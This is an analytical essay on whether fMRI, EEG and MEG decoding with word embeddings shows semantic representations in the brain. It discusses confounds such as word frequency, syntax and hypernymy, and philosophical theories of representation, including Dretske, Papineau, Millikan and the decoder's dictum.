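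*Decoding semantic representations in mind and brain* (Frisby, Halai and colleagues, 2023), a review of 100 brain imaging papers, may give the most useful definition for brain research. It defines semantic representations by two functions. They express which things are similar in kind, even when those things look different, have different names or call for different actions, as a hummingbird and an ostrich do. They also support inference, so someone who reads about a trip to a restaurant can infer that the diner had to pay, even if the text never mentions it.

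This definition is useful because a brain state can fail to meet it. A state that reflected only how common a word is would group "hummingbird" with other rare words, and would not help anyone infer that hummingbirds can fly. It is also hard to show that a state meets the definition with decoding alone, because a decoder's score depends on whether similar words produce similar activity, which is at most evidence of the first function.

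Researchers who agree that they are looking for concepts still disagree about the form concepts take. Frisby and colleagues distinguish three kinds of theory. In the first, seeing a cardinal activates a separate unit for the category "bird". In the second, it activates a set of features, such as being red and being able to fly. In the third, it produces a pattern whose individual elements have no meaning on their own, but which as a whole is close to the pattern for "goldfinch" and far from the one for "canoe". A classifier can learn to tell birds from boats whichever theory is true. Word2vec and GloVe vectors have the form the third theory describes, but successfully decoding them is not evidence for that theory over the other two.

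### Meaning without words

A study can be semantic in one of these senses and not in another. For *A Continuous Semantic Space* (Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2012), five men, three of whom co-wrote the paper, watched two hours of film clips in a scanner. One observer labelled the objects and actions in every second of the clips. The researchers then fitted an encoding model to find how strongly each category raised or lowered the activity of each voxel. In the resulting "semantic space", two categories are close together if they affect the same voxels in similar ways. Four dimensions of this space were common to most participants.

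This study examines how the brain responds to kinds of things. It does not test word meaning, because the participants watched films and the observer supplied the words. Someone who had never learned the word "wolf" could respond to a wolf on screen in the same way.

It is also uncertain how much of the space is conceptual. Huth and colleagues ask whether seeing people and seeing other animals produce similar brain activity because both have visible features such as hair, or because both can move by themselves. They think the answer depends on the brain region. Voxels at the back and underside of the brain probably reflect how things look, since earlier research had found a similar organisation there in humans and monkeys. Voxels in frontal and medial parietal cortex probably reflect concepts. Frisby and colleagues describe a later comparison that supports this, in which activity in the rear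 areas followed complex visual structure more closely and semantic structure was clearer further forward.

The first of the four dimensions separates people, vehicles and animals from sky, buildings and plants. Huth and colleagues relate it to the amount of motion on screen, which is known to have a large effect on the blood response. They had included a measure of total motion in the regression, mainly to deal with early visual areas. The dimension is still easy to describe conceptually, as mobile versus immobile things, but we can't tell from that description whether the brain was responding to the concept or to the movement.

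### How other properties get into embeddings

Studies that use word embeddings have a similar problem with their features. Sassenhagen and Fiebach (2020), in *Traces of Meaning Itself*, point out that word2vec has to predict more than 100,000 words from their neighbours using only a few hundred numbers per word, so it cannot memorise every combination and has to find patterns that many words share. Lions and tigers rarely live in the same places, for instance, but texts about them have a lot in common, and word2vec can save space by recording what those texts share.

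The program keeps whatever helps it predict words, and only some of that is meaning. A gap between "the" and "was" nearly always needs a noun, so recording which words are nouns helps. Grammatical class helps with almost every gap in every text. FastText, the later version of word2vec that Sassenhagen and Fiebach used, also builds a word's vector partly from pieces of the word. Endings such as "-ness" and "-ed" contribute directly to the vector, and words that merely share some spelling can get slightly more similar vectors.

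Word frequency affects word vectors in several ways. In a table of raw co-occurrence counts, a common word has large numbers in most columns because it occurs often. In a program such as word2vec, training adjusts a common word's numbers many times, while a rare word's numbers stay closer to their random starting values. Scaling all vectors to the same length, as Mitchell and colleagues did with their verb counts, removes some of this effect. It can't remove all of it, because rare words also tend to occur in different kinds of text from common ones.

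Word embeddings contain some information about hypernymy because general and specific terms share contexts. People write much of the same things about birds as about robins, such as that they sing and build nests, but "bird" also occurs in texts about ostriches and penguins. In *Does the brain represent words?*, Gauthier and Ivanova cite Fu and colleagues (2014), who used embeddings to learn hierarchies of general and specific terms. They cite Mikolov and colleagues (2013), who described linguistic regularities in such vectors, for more complex features of syntax and semantics.

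Sassenhagen and Fiebach showed with four examples how embeddings can capture a relation between meanings. They added the vector for "young" to the vectors for "cat", "dog", "duck" and "cow", and looked up the word nearest to each result. They got "kitten", "puppy" and "duckling" for the first three, but "goat" for "cow". The vectors clearly contain some approximate information about meaning.

These properties are each spread over many of the 300 dimensions, and a single dimension partly reflects several of them. A researcher therefore can't remove frequency by deleting certain dimensions and decoding the rest.

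### A decoder that recovers no meaning

The effect of this on a decoding score is easier to see in an artificial case where the properties do have their own columns. Suppose each word has a vector of two numbers, $(f, m)$, where $f$ is its frequency and $m$ stands for its meaning. Suppose also that a decoder recovers the frequency of every word exactly and nothing about its meaning, so for a word $u$ it always returns $(f_u, 0)$.

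Pairwise accuracy normally compares correlations, but with only two numbers per word, a correlation is always 1 or −1 (when it is defined at all), so it is better to use squared distances here. If we match the decoded vectors for words $u$ and $v$ to the right words, the two squared distances add up to

$$D_{\text{right}} = m_u^2 + m_v^2$$

If we swap them, the total is

$$D_{\text{swapped}} = \big[(f_u - f_v)^2 + m_v^2\big] + \big[(f_u - f_v)^2 + m_u^2\big]$$

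The terms for meaning are the same in both totals, so they cancel:

$$D_{\text{swapped}} - D_{\text{right}} = 2(f_u - f_v)^2$$

This is positive whenever the two frequencies differ, so the decoder matches the pair correctly regardless of what the words mean. If no two words in the test have the same frequency, its pairwise accuracy is 1.

Suppose "time" is $(6, 1)$ and "walnut" is $(2, 4)$, and the decoder returns $(6, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. The squared distances add up to 1 + 16 = 17 for the right matching and 32 + 17 = 49 for the swapped one, so the decoder passes. If we shuffled the second number among all the words in the vocabulary, so that "walnut" got the meaning of "hope" and "hope" the meaning of "lantern", the decoder would still get every pair right.

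Pereira's version of the test, which uses only the best of the four possible matches, gives the same result if we use squared distance instead of correlation. The closest right match has a squared distance equal to the smaller of $m_u^2$ and $m_v^2$, and the closest wrong match has that value plus $(f_u - f_v)^2$. A test that takes one decoded vector at a time, as rank accuracy does, is harder to pass. If "reason" were $(3, 1)$, the squared distance from the decoded vector for "walnut" would be 16 to "walnut" but only 2 to "reason".

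Frequency accounts for a much smaller part of real embeddings, and real decoders are very noisy, so frequency alone should not give perfect accuracy. The example shows only that pairwise accuracy could not rule out a frequency-only decoder, not that any published decoder works this way. A decoder that returned $(0, m)$ would also score 1 as long as no two words had the same $m$. Testing both decoders on pairs of words with the same frequency would tell them apart, because the frequency-only decoder would score at chance.

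### Frequency and the look of a word

Word frequency is the clearest of the three rival explanations that Gauthier and Ivanova name, because it is not part of a word's meaning. "Buy" and "purchase" mean nearly the same thing but differ considerably in frequency, while many unrelated words are equally common. The brain could respond to rare words because they are more surprising, or because they tend to be longer and take up more of a reader's field of view.

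The error analysis in *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* shows how these properties are mixed together in practice. The data came from electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which record the brain's electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head, fast enough to follow single words. The decoder predicted an embedding from these signals and output the word whose embedding was closest. For "night", the top five words were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". Other outputs had little to do with meaning. When people read *The Little Prince* in French, the decoder tended to replace long words such as "décidément" with other long words that were unrelated in meaning, and words containing hyphens, apostrophes or accents with words that also contained them.

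The researchers then compared each wrong first guess with the true word. In almost all the datasets, the two matched in part of speech more often than chance would predict, and also in number of letters. In some datasets, they also shared a first or last letter more often than chance would predict. These properties are hard to separate, since words such as "of" and "the" are short, very common and in grammatical classes of their own. A decoder that recovered only one of these properties would therefore seem to recover the others to some extent.

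When readers and listeners had the same text, the decoder's wrong guesses matched the true word's length more often for readers and its part of speech more often for listeners. The decoder predicted the same kind of embedding for both groups, so the difference is unlikely to come from the embeddings. The researchers conclude that separating semantic representations from syntactic and sensory features remains an open challenge.

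The ten most common words make up about a quarter of ordinary text, so a decoder could score well by favouring them. To prevent this, the researchers also calculated accuracy for each word separately and then averaged over words. This stops common words from dominating the score, but the decoder could still use a brain response to word frequency to narrow down its guesses.

Sassenhagen and Fiebach tested directly whether the information they decoded was semantic. They used EEG recordings of 75 people reading 960 English nouns and 35 people reading 150 German nouns, one word at a time. Since all the words were nouns, differences in part of speech could not explain successful decoding. They reduced the word vectors to eight factors, and three linguists proposed a label for each factor after looking at the seven words at either end. The first factor in both languages was concreteness. In English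 it ran from "walnut", "sprig" and "magnolia" to "effort", "hope" and "validity". Another factor in both languages separated places from people. The EEG recordings predicted a word's position on both factors better than chance in each language. Sassenhagen and Fiebach conclude that at least some of the success of word vectors comes from semantic information.

The word lists suggest that two of the English factors may partly reflect word frequency. The abstract end of the concreteness factor has everyday words such as "interest" and "reason", while the concrete end has rare ones such as "sprig" and "tumbler". Similarly, the factor for places and people has "area" and "floor" at one end and "poesy", "heretic" and "buffoon" at the other. A brain response to frequency could help to predict either factor. The German version of the places and people factor contrasts words like "Insel" (island)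 and "Strand" (beach) with words like "Onkel" (uncle) and "Soldat" (soldier), which are all familiar. The German result is therefore harder to attribute to frequency, although it comes from far fewer words.

### Syntax, and what is left without it

Syntax and meaning are different, but they are too closely related to separate completely. Nouns often name things and verbs often name actions. Grammatical differences between verbs can also reflect differences in meaning. Reilly and colleagues note that we can say "the boy broke the window" and "the boy hit the window", but we can say only "the window broke", not "the window hit". This is because "break" describes a change in the window, while "hit" describes only movement and contact. A study that removed every grammatical difference between these verbs would also remove some of the difference in their meaning.

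Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, proposed a way to separate the two in the language model GPT-2. For each sentence that their participants had heard, they generated ten others with the same grammatical structure and different words. "The cat is on the mat", for example, might go with "This boat floats near the shore". They then fed the new sentences to GPT-2 and averaged its internal activity. The idea is that the activity $\Psi$ for any one of these sentences $w'$ is the sum of a part $\bar\psi$ that belongs to the shared structure and a part $z$ that belongs to that particular sentence:

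$$\Psi(w') = \bar\psi + z_{w'}$$

If the $z$ parts vary around zero, they cancel out in an average over many sentences, leaving only $\bar\psi$. Caucheteux and colleagues call $\bar\psi$ the syntactic representation and define semantics as the rest of the model's word-level and sentence-level activity.

They applied the method to fMRI recordings of 345 people listening to stories. Their measure was a brain score, the correlation between the brain activity predicted from a set of features and the recorded activity. The score for semantics was the score for GPT-2's full activity minus the score for the syntactic average. They found that syntax and semantics were both spread widely over the cortex and overlapped, which they took as evidence against separate modules.

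As a check, Caucheteux and colleagues trained a simple model to predict several properties of the words from GPT-2's activity. This model predicted the part of speech and the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree equally well from the syntactic average and from the full activity. It could predict three other properties, which they call "semantic features", only from the full activity: the semantic category of a content word, its word embedding, and its frequency. The average had apparently lost these three, as it should if it contained only syntax.

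Gauthier and Ivanova see frequency as one of the main reasons to doubt the label "semantic", whereas Caucheteux and colleagues count it as semantic because it is not syntactic. They acknowledge that their definition is "very coarse" and that it also makes emotional value and style semantic, although these arguably do not mean anything, since they need not refer to a state of the world. The glossary by Reilly and colleagues supports the broader use for emotional value, since it includes the contempt in "cur" as part of the word's meaning, but its definition would not include frequency.

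The researchers had already allowed for some properties of the sound, such as the number of words and speech sounds per scan, so those should not explain the semantic score. But if much of the cortex responds to rare words or changes of style, this method will make semantics look widespread, even if only a few regions process meaning. The method could also count some meaning as syntax. If sentences with the same structure tend to share some meaning, for example because their subjects usually name whoever performs the action, that meaning remains in the average.

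### Hypernymy as a part of meaning

Hypernymy, such as the relation of "bird" to "robin", is part of meaning, unlike word frequency. Reilly and colleagues list it among the relations that structure word meaning, along with part-whole relations and synonymy. But the fact that a robin is a bird is only part of the meaning of "robin", which also includes whatever distinguishes robins from penguins.

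The film study by Huth and colleagues is a good test of this, because hypernyms were part of its method. The labels came from WordNet, a database that people compiled by hand and that records which categories belong to which others. The observer used 1,364 labels, and the researchers added 341 more general categories that followed from them. Whenever the observer had tagged a wolf, for instance, they also entered "canine", "carnivore", "placental mammal", "mammal", "vertebrate", "chordate", "organism" and "whole". The model's predicted response $r$ to a wolf is the sum of the weights $b$ for all of these:

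$$r_{\text{wolf}} = b_{\text{wolf}} + b_{\text{canine}} + b_{\text{carnivore}} + \dots + b_{\text{whole}}$$

A fox would have the same sum except for the first term. If foxes rarely appear in the films, the penalty on large weights keeps $b_{\text{fox}}$ close to zero, and the model predicts roughly the response to canines in general. Foxes and wolves can then be close together in the semantic space because WordNet puts them in one category, even if the brain responds to them quite differently.

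Huth and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A surgeon appeared only four times in the films, and "surgeon" is near "person" in the space at least partly because WordNet classifies surgeons as people. They reply that the bias affects only rare categories. "Athlete" appeared 282 times and "man" 1,482 times, and the two differed greatly in the model although both come under "person". They also repeated the analysis with only the observer's labels and report qualitatively similar results, but do not show the data. The hierarchy therefore probably did not create the main dimensions of the space.

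With the general categories added, the model could also predict 10 to 20% more voxels. This suggests that different members of a category produce similar activity, so what the model learns from one helps it predict the response to another. It is less clear whether this similarity reflects shared concepts, since members of a category, such as wolves and foxes, can also look alike.

The four shared dimensions capture broad distinctions, such as social versus non-social and living versus non-living. To see how much the dimensions leave out, Huth and colleagues used their models to identify which 18-second stretch of film a person had been watching. They identified the right stretch 76% of the time with the full set of categories and 49% of the time with only the four dimensions, compared with 1.9% for guessing. The four dimensions also miss the difference between large and small objects, which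 other experiments had found in the brain. So the evidence supports a claim about broad categories of things that people see. "Semantic space" is an acceptable name for this if readers remember that the space is coarse and that some of it may be visual.

In Sassenhagen and Fiebach's EEG recordings, word vectors predict part of the brain's response that hypernymy does not. Sassenhagen and Fiebach compared two encoding models of the same data, one using the word vectors and the other using only the distances between words in the hierarchy of WordNet or its German equivalent. Both models predicted the response to new words, especially between 300 and 500 milliseconds after a word appeared, but the word vectors did significantly better. Gauthier and Ivanova had suggested that one could just as well say that a decoder like Pereira's has captured "hypernymy relations", but that description would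 be too narrow for these recordings, at least.

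## What "representation" requires beyond decodable information

Correlation is the weakest thing "representation" could mean, and Gauthier uses the example of a tree's shadow to show that it is too weak. The length of the shadow varies with the time of day, so anyone could fit a regression that predicts the time from the length, at least for mornings, and test it on new days, yet the shadow doesn't represent the time. Decoding studies do much the same with voxels.

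A real mechanism connecting words to brain activity isn't enough to make that activity a representation, since a real mechanism also connects the sun to a tree's shadow. Saying that brains are different doesn't help, because the notion of representation is supposed to explain how they differ. A sundial's shadow, however, arguably does represent the time, because people built the sundial to tell the time and use it for that. Philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to explain how the sundial differs from the tree in terms that would also apply to a brain, which has no person inside it reading its activity.

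### Information and what it is for

The philosopher Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from a strict version of correlation. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The connection has to come from some lawful regularity, so a coincidence doesn't count, however long it lasts. Philosophers often call this natural information.

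Dretske requires a probability of 1 because lower thresholds have odd results. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a word is a noun (0.91) and that it names a food (0.91), but not that it is a noun that names a food, because the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. A decoder that gets a quarter of its pairs wrong can't establish that brain activity carries information in this strict sense, although the errors may come from the scanner rather than the brain. Neuroscientists generally use "information" in a weaker sense, to mean that the activity makes some stimuli more probable than others.

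Even on a strict definition of information, a signal that carries one piece of information also carries others nested in it. Dretske notes that a signal carrying the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. Similarly, brain activity that showed that a reader had just seen "walnut" would also show, to anyone who knows English, that the word is a noun, has six letters, is fairly rare and names something edible. If carrying information were enough for representation, the activity would represent all of these facts, and we would have no reason to call it semantic rather than orthographic.

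Representation also differs from information in that it can be false. A fuel gauge reading that occurs when the tank is empty does not carry the information that the tank contains petrol, but a patch of blue ink on a map can represent a lake that doesn't exist. According to Dretske, the ink has the function of carrying information about water, and keeps that function even when it fails to perform it. Brain states acquire such functions through learning. When a child who has learned to recognise birds calls an aeroplane "bird", the child's brain state misrepresents the aeroplane because that state developed to carry the information that something is a bird.

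Researchers normally score a decoder against the word on the screen. Suppose a participant misreads "pear" as "bear" and thinks of the animal. A decoder that recovered this thought would output something close to "bear", and the experimenters would count that as an error. A decoder that picked up the look of the letters might do better on that trial. Scoring against the stimulus therefore favours brain states that follow the stimulus, even though one mark of a representation is that it can differ from the stimulus and still guide the person's behaviour.

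Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, adds a condition about control. A representational system is any system whose function is to indicate how things stand, which includes a tachometer and a doorbell. For such a system to matter to an organism's thinking, its information must also help direct what the organism does, and must do so because of what it indicates. A photograph of a black horse can cover a hole in the wall, but its content makes no difference, since a photograph of a white cow would cover the hole just as well. The same could be true of brain activity. If rare words produced a stronger response that simply slowed the reader down, "walnut" and "sprig" might have the same effect, and any difference in meaning that a decoder found between them would not affect what the reader did.

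### Producers and consumers

Other philosophers put even more weight on the user of a signal. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys in Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. The monkey that calls is the signal's producer, and the monkey that responds is its consumer. In Papineau's view, the consumer's response fixes what the call means. Producer and consumer can also be two systems in one brain, such as a visual system and a system that controls movement.

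In Papineau's general formula, a consumer responds to a state $R$ with behaviour $B$, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve some end $E$. The state $R$ then represents the condition $C$ under which $B$ will bring about $E$. For example, a monkey looks up when it hears a certain call, and looking up helps it to survive if there is an eagle overhead, so the call represents an eagle.

On this account, a state can correlate mostly with something it doesn't represent. Papineau imagines that the vervets are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. The calls would still mean "eagle", because looking up in response is useful only when there is an eagle. A decoder trained on recordings of these calls would mostly predict clouds. It would be accurate, and the calls would be representations, but anyone who inferred their content from the decoder's predictions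 would get it wrong.

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) gives a similar account, based on what Millikan calls proper functions. A thing's proper function is roughly whatever earlier things of its type did that explains why the type has persisted. The eyeblink reflex's function is to keep dirt out of the eye, even if most blinks keep out nothing. A descriptive representation is true under whatever condition must hold for its user to succeed in the way evolution or learning designed that user to succeed. For example, my belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can keep me dry, other than by luck, only if the umbrella is there.

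Some bacteria give a more extreme example. Oxygen is poisonous to them, and they contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, pull them down along the Earth's magnetic field into water with less of it. The magnets correlate almost perfectly with magnetic north and only loosely with oxygen. But the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain that, on Millikan's theory, the magnets direct the bacterium away from oxygen, not towards north, because the bacterium needs to avoid oxygen.

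The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* groups together theories that make content depend at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use a representation. A decoding score gives no direct evidence about these functions. Dretske and Papineau both hold theories of this kind, though they would disagree about some brain states, because Dretske looks mainly at the information a state developed to carry and Papineau at what the system that uses it needs.

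### A neuron with no axon

Neuroscientists reached a similar view without the evolutionary theory. deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, say that a representation has both content, the information a signal carries, and function, the effect it can have on thinking and behaviour. They imagine two neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a brain area that specialises in visual motion. Both receive the same input and respond to every stimulus in the same way, but one has no axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signal to other cells. An experimenter with an electrode could decode motion equally well from either. But only the neuron with an axon represents motion for the animal, because the other neuron's signal doesn't reach any other cell.

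A more realistic example is a neuron that responds in detail to complex sounds. While the animal sleeps, the neuron's signal only startles it awake at any loud noise. An experimenter could still decode the complex sounds, but to the sleeping animal the signal indicates only that there was a loud noise. So what a neuron represents can change even when its responses and the decoder's accuracy stay the same.

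deCharms and Zador also describe how to look for a function. One method is to disturb the signal, by destroying tissue or stimulating it, and see whether behaviour changes. Another uses the random noise in neural activity. If the two neurons in MT have separate noise, the noise of the connected neuron will influence the animal's decisions, and that of the isolated neuron will not. An experimenter can therefore ask whether accidental variations in a signal, with the stimulus held constant, predict variations in what the animal does. If the two neurons had identical noise, only disturbing them would tell them apart.

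Function without content isn't enough for representation either. deCharms and Zador imagine a pacemaker neuron that fires ten times a second whatever the animal sees or does. Destroying it would change behaviour because the circuit fails without it, but its firing carries no information about the stimulus.

Whether a cell represents something also depends on the task. A cone cell in the retina helps to represent the brightness of one point in the image, but it doesn't explicitly represent upward movement, because it responds to many stimuli that don't move upward. The activity of a neuron in visual area MT closely tracks movement and also predicts what the animal will perceive. So asking whether a region represents meaning is incomplete without specifying which task the region helps to perform, as Gauthier and Ivanova also argue.

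### The decoder's dictum

Despite these distinctions, many researchers go straight from decoding to representation. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the principle behind this step the decoder's dictum. It holds that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. The authors mostly discuss experiments on vision, where scientists know a good deal about what each area does from other methods. They reconstruct the case for the dictum roughly as follows:

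1. If a decoder can distinguish two conditions, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it from that pattern, because the brain itself has to.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that allows the brain to use it.
4. A linear classifier is similar enough to the brain's own way of reading its signals to show which information is in such a format.
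5. So decoding with a linear classifier is good evidence of representation.

The fourth premise does most of the work. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the activities $x_i$ of the voxels or neurons, with weights $w_i$, and chooses one condition or the other according to whether

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > \theta$$

for some threshold $\theta$. In simple models, a neuron does much the same. Its connections weight the signals that reach it, and it fires if their total is high enough. Information that a linear classifier can find is therefore information that one further neuron could, in principle, pick out in one step.

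Format matters because, if decodable information were enough for representation, the retina would count as representing the meaning of printed words. It contains all the visual information the brain receives about a word. A sufficiently powerful non-linear program could read the letters from retinal activity, look up the word's embedding, and so "decode" its meaning. Those who treat decodability as evidence of representation agree that this would not show that the retina represents meaning, so they restrict their claim to linear methods.

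Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy". Training finds whatever weights separate the conditions, so a classifier can use any consistent difference between them, whether or not the brain does. A neuron could compute some weighted sum, but it doesn't follow that any neuron computes the one the classifier learned. The resemblance between decoder and neuron is even weaker in Pereira's study, where the decoder combined blood-oxygen readings from 5,000 voxels scattered over several brain networks. It is hard to believe that any process in the brain adds up the same signals.

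Their main example is line orientation in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. Neurons there respond to lines at particular angles, and those that prefer similar angles sit together in columns. Linear classifiers can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from fMRI, but researchers still disagree about why this works, because voxels are usually too large to isolate a column and each should average over many preferences. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more columns of one kind than another, orientation preferences may be broadly biased across V1's map of the visual field, or the classifier may be using responses to the edges of the stimulus. On the last two explanations, the classifier succeeds without using the fine pattern of columns in which V1 encodes orientation.

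Decoding scores alone would wrongly suggest that V1, rather than MT, is the brain's motion area. Most neurons in MT encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet Ritchie and colleagues cite an fMRI study by Seymour and others in which classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. This difference may be explained by another group's finding that V1 and its neighbours respond more strongly to some directions than others, a bias that was absent in MT.

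These examples don't quite refute the dictum. V1 really does represent orientation, and some of its neurons are sensitive to motion, so the dictum's conclusion is true in the first case and at least partly true in the second. What the examples show is that a decoder can be right about a region for the wrong reason. How much this matters depends on how often decoding succeeds where there is no representation. By Bayes' rule, for a region that either represents a feature ($R$) or doesn't, a successful decoding $D$ changes the odds like this:

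$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(\text{not } R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}$$

Suppose decoding works in 90% of regions that represent a feature and 5% of those that don't. If a region has a 50% chance of representing the feature before the test, successful decoding raises that to about 95%. If decoding also works in 60% of the regions that don't represent the feature, it raises the chance only to 60%. I made up these numbers, and Ritchie and colleagues don't estimate the real ones. But if classifiers are as greedy as Ritchie and colleagues say, the second case is closer to the truth, and successful decoding is some evidence of representation, but not strong evidence.

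For word meaning, the 60% might even be too low. Almost any brain process that responds to words also responds to their length, sound, frequency or grammatical class, and embeddings contain some information about most of these.

### Three defences of the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues collected examples of researchers inferring representation from decodability, because scientists often answer philosophers' criticisms by saying that nobody reasons that way. The examples come from papers on fMRI, EEG, MEG and single-cell recordings. One influential review defined decoding as reading out "representational content" from measured activity, and another paper defined a property as "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neurons' activities is enough to read it out. Some of their other quotations are more cautious, such as one paper's statement that its method "may be extended" to the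 study of mental content. They also mention studies that avoid the inference. One team decoded the shape of objects from the part of V1 that handles central vision, although the objects had appeared off to the side. The team concluded that later areas send signals back to V1, not that V1 represents shapes.

A stronger defence applies the dictum only to the regions where decoding works best. Early visual areas contain some information about an object's category, but inferior temporal cortex, which many other studies link to object recognition, usually contains more. The motion result is a direct counterexample, because the less specialised area gave the better score. Poor scores can also mislead. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study by Dubois and others that compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in macaques. In one set of areas, the neurons clearly distinguished individual faces,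 but decoders using fMRI could not. The lower score of Pereira's decoder with the brain's language network is therefore weaker evidence that the network carries less meaning than the rest of the brain.

The best defence of calling decoded information a representation is to show that it predicts what people do, since it then seems that the brain must be using it. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects while researchers decoded the category of each shape from their brains. Both the early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex, a region involved in recognising objects, contained the information. But decoding from the lateral occipital complex worked only on trials where the person answered correctly, while decoding from the early areas worked equally well whether or not the answer was right. This suggests that the answers depended on information in the lateral occipital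 complex.

Ritchie and colleagues accept that predicting behaviour from a region's activity is evidence of representation, but they don't think it is enough. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone sees a visual illusion, because V1 influences the later areas that produce the experience. A region can also carry information that the brain can't use in that format, but that reliably accompanies the information it does use. This objection is partly about what a region represents, rather than whether it represents anything. If later areas use V1's signals about edges to work out what an object is, V1 has a consumer, and on Papineau's theory it represents edges. But predicting behaviour can't justify the claim that V1 represents the object.

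### Their own proposal

Ritchie and colleagues suggest keeping decoding but connecting the structure of brain activity to behaviour through a psychological model of how people use information. Psychologists have long described a person's judgments with a "psychological space", in which things that people find similar are close together. Models of categorisation use distances in this space to predict which category people will choose and how long they will take. If patterns of brain activity have the same structure as the psychological space, the same models should predict behaviour from those patterns.

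One example compares people's similarity ratings of animals and objects with the similarity of the brain activity that pictures of them produce. Where the two agreed, a single dimension best explained the brain activity. It ran from less to more animate things, with no sharp line between living and non-living.

Their other example uses reaction times. A linear classifier divides the space of activity patterns with a boundary, and the distance of a pattern $x$ from that boundary is

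$$d(x) = \frac{\left|\sum_i w_i x_i - \theta\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

According to an extension of signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, evidence is less ambiguous the farther it is from the boundary, so people should respond faster as this distance, $d$, increases. Ritchie and Carlson found this pattern with both fMRI and MEG when people sorted pictures into categories.

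A link between reaction times and distances from the classifier's decision boundary is better evidence than accuracy alone, because the classifier isn't trained on reaction times and the theory predicts how they should vary. But the link is still a correlation. A neuron with no axon could respond exactly like its connected neighbour, and a population of such neurons would give the same distances and predict the same reaction times without contributing to them. Ritchie and colleagues say only that such a link "may warrant" a conclusion about representation, and that the results so far aren't enough.

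Word frequency can also confound the result, because people recognise common words faster than rare ones. If a classifier separated abstract from concrete words partly by how common they were, a word's distance from the classifier's boundary could predict reaction times even if the brain's representation of concreteness played no part in the response. The test would need words of equal frequency, and preferably a task in which people judged concreteness rather than just recognised the word.

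### When "representation" means less

Not everyone thinks that representation needs a function or a consumer. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that talk of content is a useful gloss on a scientific theory. The theory describes what a system computes, and the gloss relates this to the ability being explained. In the discussion of *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about attempts to explain mental content in natural terms, Egan objected that neither information nor biological function gives a state one determinate content. For example, looking up at the vervets' call works if there is an eagle, but "eagle", "dangerous bird" and "danger from above" may all describe the conditions under which it works. For Egan, we choose among these descriptions by what is helpful to say, and the biology needn't settle the choice.

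Egan's position makes it easier to call brain activity semantic, but the label still has to be a gloss on a theory. If someone had a theory of how a region's activity helps a person understand sentences, "semantic representation" could be a good summary of it. A decoding study provides a regression between activity and embeddings, which doesn't specify what the brain computes, so there isn't yet a theory to gloss.

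Many working scientists use "representation" in an even weaker sense, to mean information in a region that a linear read-out can extract. The decoder's dictum is then nearly true by definition, because successful decoding is how one finds out that the information is available. Gauthier and Ivanova's complaint that the label covers too many cases would partly fail against this usage, since someone who uses "represents" to mean "contains information about" doesn't mean to exclude the neuron with no axon and could even accept the tree's shadow.

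The word itself may not be worth fighting over. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a blog post about philosophers who reserve representation for language, says that the dispute becomes "merely verbal" once both sides agree about what the states do, and offers to call them "schmepresentations" instead. Decoding researchers could likewise keep using "representation" to mean decodable information, as long as they drew only the conclusions that this weaker sense supports.

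In practice, researchers often claim more than that information can be decoded. Pereira and colleagues described their decoder as recovering "mental content", a claim about what a person is thinking as well as what an observer could work out from a scan. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) define a representation as a pattern of activity that "serves the purpose of conveying information" about mental content in the context of the brain's overall function. Kriegeskorte also co-wrote the paper that equated explicit representation with linear read-out. A study that shows only that information can be decoded, then draws a conclusion that requires the brain to use that information, has made a mistake, whichever definition its authors prefer.

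The thin sense also gives no reason to choose "semantic" over "syntactic" or any other label that fits the same activity, so using "semantic representation" in this sense is harmless but doesn't single out meaning.

### Who would use a semantic representation?

In the thicker sense, a semantic representation must be used by a process (a "consumer") whose success depends on what words mean. Suppose someone at a table hears "Pass me a walnut". A process in the listener's brain has to select an object, and it succeeds if it selects what the speaker asked for. In Papineau's terms, the state that the word "walnut" produces guides a behaviour (reaching) towards an end (doing what the speaker wants), and the condition for success is that the speaker wants a walnut. Success doesn't depend on how common the word is.

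Another process controls how long a reader's eyes stay on a word. Readers generally spend longer on rare words, which are harder to recognise. A state that reflected word frequency could guide this process well, and its success wouldn't depend on whether the word named a nut or a tool. Both processes might draw on activity in the same few voxels. A decoder trained on embeddings could succeed with activity that served either process, so its success wouldn't show which one used the activity.

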